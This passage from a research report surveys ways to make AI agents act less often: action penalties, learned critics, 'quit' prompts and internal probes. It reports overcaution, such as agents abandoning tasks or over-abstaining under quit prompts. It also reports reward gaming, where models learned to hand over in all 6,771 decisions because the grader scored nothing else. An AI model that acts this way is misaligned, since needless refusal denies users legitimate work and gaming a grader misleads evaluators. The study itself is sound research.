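Another approach is to make the agent pay for acting during training. Researchers developed it for game-playing and control programs before LLM agents were common. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, gave an agent one extra option, the lazy action, which leaves the decision to a default policy. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning.) Every other action reduces the reward by a fixed penalty η:

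- reward for choosing action a in state s: r(s, a) − η
- reward for the lazy action: whatever the default policy earns.

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect after action a. The lazy gap is the advantage of the best action over the default:

G(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − (average Q(s, a) under the default policy).

The agent should take control only when G(s) > η. If the default is to do nothing, this is the condition D₀ − D₁ > C from the start of the report, except that the agent learns from experience the long-term benefit of acting.

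The formula also shows when the penalty is too high. Jacq and colleagues prove that the best policy is never to act if the penalty exceeds the largest lazy gap in any state, calculated for an agent that otherwise always follows the default. If the most valuable repair in a codebase saves 90 minutes, an agent penalized 100 minutes for each repair will make none.

An agent can become passive below the limit too. In one test, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, while an apple nearby offered a small reward that ended the game. The default policy moved at random. With no penalty, the agent usually settled for the apple. With a penalty of 0.03 it learned to reach the treasure, and with 0.05 it never took control. In a version without the apple, the researchers computed the best policy directly, and at a penalty of 0.05 that policy still took control at doorways and near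 the treasure. The two versions aren't identical, but the difference in results suggests that a learning agent can give up too early, because an agent that seldom acts has few chances to discover what it would gain by acting.

With a suitable penalty, agents lost little by acting less. In the Atari game Gravitar, they kept almost all of an ordinary agent's score while taking control less than 10% of the time. In Zaxxon, they kept 80% with less than 30% control. (Each result averages only three training runs.)

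Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing Is Everything*, split the decision in two. Their agent maximises

E Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ) − c(sₜ, aₜ)],

where R is the reward, γ discounts later rewards, and c is the action cost, which is zero if the agent does nothing and positive otherwise. One policy decides whether to act at all, and another chooses the action. The first allows an action only if the expected total after acting, minus the cost, is at least as high as the expected total after waiting. The states in which it forbids action are a learned version of a deadband.

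The split matters because an agent with many possible actions can find it hard to learn to do nothing. In a driving simulator, the agent could set its acceleration to any value from −1 to 1, and every value except exactly zero incurred a fixed penalty. An ordinary learning program rarely picks exactly zero, so it is penalized at nearly every step. A separate yes-or-no decision about whether to act makes zero easy to choose. The two-part agent scored 2.63, compared with 0.24 for the same learning method without the split. It also did better at managing investments with a fee for each transfer (26.4 against 19.6) and at landing a simulated spacecraft (58.8 against 49.8). The ordinary agents could also do nothing, so having that option doesn't explain the improvement by itself.

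An LLM agent similarly has countless possible edits to choose from, but only one way to make none. Asking it first whether anything needs to change, and only then what to change, would apply the same idea.

Mguni and colleagues also built a version that limits the number of actions. The agent sees how many it has left and receives a large penalty if it exceeds the limit, so it learns to save them for where they matter. This may be easier to set up than a penalty for each action if the owner knows how many patches the reviewers can handle each week but not how much to penalize each one.

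For LLM agents, the designer must also decide what counts as an action. Suppose fixing a bug saves 90 minutes and takes 12 tool calls, ten of which only read files or run tests. A penalty of 8 minutes per call totals 96 minutes, so the agent leaves the bug alone. The per-call penalty also gives the agent a reason to skip the checks that prevent needless edits. A single penalty of 20 minutes for the finished patch leaves a gain of 70 minutes and adds no penalty for checking.

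### Learning from actions not taken

A record of an agent's work shows what followed the actions it took, but not whether doing less would have worked as well. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use tools and talk to a user. At each of 1,036 decision points, they copied the environment, forced the agent to take one kind of action for a single turn, and then let it finish the task freely. They did this for whichever of these four kinds of action were available: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one.

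This produced 3,115 outcomes, each with a score of

utility = success − λ · interaction cost − η · critical error,

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation. Both weights, λ and η, were 1. Suppose one action succeeds 70% of the time, costs 0.3 and has a 5% risk of a critical error. Its expected utility is 0.35. An action that succeeds only 60% of the time, but costs 0.1 and has a 2% risk, is better at 0.48.

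The researchers trained a small model, SURE-Act, to predict these outcomes and choose the best kind of action at each turn, overriding the main agent when the two disagreed. When SURE-Act was used throughout the task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the agent's score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training data covered only a single forced action followed by the agent's own choices, so SURE-Act was not trained on the effects of a long series of overrides.

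A simple counter now makes SURE-Act return control to the agent for the rest of the task if it chooses the same kind of action three times in a row. This cut overrides to 23% of decision points and turned the loss into a gain of 0.034 over the agent's own score. On 89 held-out groups of tasks, the gain was 0.0575 with a main agent of 4 billion parameters, 0.022 with 8 billion and 0.025 with 14 billion.

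In a separate comparison, the researchers varied the number of identical choices that triggered the handover.

| Identical choices before handover | Decisions overridden (familiar / new tasks) | Change in score, familiar tasks | Change in score, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9% / 10% | +0.038 | +0.036 |
| 3 | 19% / 20% | +0.036 | +0.023 |
| 4 | 31% / 32% | +0.035 | +0.004 |
| 5 | 44% / 42% | +0.012 | −0.007 |

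The less SURE-Act intervened, the better the agent did, as one would expect from the disruption threshold for critics.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from learning. In the same test, SURE-Act gained 0.028, while a rule that overrode the agent about as often, but always with the same kind of action, gained 0.008. That difference could be due to chance. On new groups of tasks, SURE-Act was no better than chance at identifying the best action. When the researchers repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 48% of the decision points they checked. The gains with the two smaller agents are also uncertain once the analysis allows for similarities between tasks in the same group. All these results come from one benchmark and fairly small models. Liu, Jiao and colleagues add that critical errors became more common with SURE-Act, so the higher scores don't mean greater safety.

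Their attempt to use a second benchmark failed because only one choice could score above zero. To save time, they cut off each trial after a fixed number of turns, but the benchmark's grader gave unfinished trials a score of zero. Only handing the task over ended a trial properly, and the trained models learned to do that in all 6,771 decisions. Coding agents similarly learn to edit because doing nothing can never earn them a reward.

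### Prompts that let an agent quit

An owner who can't train a model can still change its instructions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools. One prompt told the agent only that it could quit. Another told it that it must quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model then graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

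Merely offering the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The stricter prompt raised it by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet responded most strongly, quitting 72% of tasks and raising its safety score from 1.02 to 2.23. The three Llama models quit fewer than 9% of tasks and hardly changed.

The average loss of helpfulness was small, but it varied between models. The six proprietary models, which quit most often, lost about 0.10 on average, and GPT-4o lost 0.31. Several of the others scored slightly higher than before. The tasks were also deliberately ambiguous and risky, so quitting was often sensible, and we can't tell from them how often an agent with this prompt would abandon a safe, clear task. An agent that took the prompt literally would hardly ever edit code, because it can rarely rule out every negative consequence. Gloaguen and colleagues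 found that even their much milder "abstain or fix" prompt increased over-abstention.

A safety prompt also does little about trivial but harmless corrections. To discourage those, it would have to mention the reviewer's time.

### Reading the decision inside the model

A model's internal state may contain better information about whether to act than its behaviour shows. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a set of tasks ranging from easy questions to ones a model can hardly answer without a tool. With ordinary instructions, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

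The researchers first recorded which tasks each model failed without tools. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict these failures from the numbers inside the model just before it began to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probes ranked the first as more likely to need it 89 to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

To use this signal, the software starts the model's reply with a sentence stating either that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there. The next table compares six-model averages for this method and for a prompt telling the model that tools are expensive and asking it to use them sparingly.

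| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt to use tools sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| Probe and opening sentence | −0.48 | −1.7 |

The prompt also suppressed calls that the models needed. The probe was more selective, cutting 0.66 calls per easy task but only 0.24 per hard one. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool could sharply reduce accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described tool calls without making them. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples did not consistently reduce tool calls.

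In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a probe of the open model GPT-OSS missed 26% of the steps that needed a tool and gave a false alert on 23% of those that didn't. Probing also requires access to the model's internal state, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

Most tool calls in When2Tool only calculate something or look it up, so they aren't interventions. The probe predicts whether the model would fail without a tool. An agent that finds a misspelled log message needs a tool to correct it, so such a probe would classify the tool call as necessary. To detect that a correction isn't worth making, a probe would have to be trained on examples of such corrections. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) shows that a probe can also often tell whether a model is about to call a tool. A monitor with both signals could flag a call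 that the model is about to make but doesn't appear to need.

### Trained restraint or an outside limit

An owner can also enforce a deadband in ordinary code, without changing the model. The code can run the agent only when a deviation is large enough, or it can let the agent propose changes and block those that respond to smaller deviations.

A limit set outside the agent is much easier to inspect than one learned in training. If the threshold for a slow web page is 12.4 milliseconds, an engineer can read it, predict what will happen at 12 and at 13, and change it in a minute. Finding a trained agent's threshold takes hundreds of trials, and a new model or a reworded prompt may shift it.

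Trained restraint can take more context into account than fixed rules can. A deadband needs a measurable quantity, such as load time, so it can't help an agent decide whether to rewrite a clumsy function. An agent following a rule to ignore all spelling mistakes would leave one on the payment page, whereas a trained agent might recognise that customers will see it. A trained agent could also read in a planning document that the owner will retire the program next month, and leave its minor faults alone.

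An outside limit with a badly chosen threshold makes the same mistake every time, so the mistake is easier to find and correct. Trained restraint can work well on familiar tasks but fail on new ones, as happened to some extent with the agents that learned to stop and with SURE-Act.

Two of these systems combine a trained model with a simple rule outside the model, and in both the rule produced the clearer improvement. For Copilot, Microsoft's team kept the model fixed and stopped the editor from repeating suggestions the user had ignored. Dismissed suggestions fell by 22%, more than twice the reduction from the new model and settings, although the figures come from different experiments. For SURE-Act, the handover rule turned a loss into a gain, while the contribution of the learned choices remained uncertain.

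But an outside rule of this kind can only block actions the agent proposes. It can't help when the agent overlooks a serious fault or wrongly concludes that a failed repair is complete, because the agent then proposes nothing. An owner whose agent abstains too often therefore has to improve the agent itself, through its training, its instructions or the information it receives.
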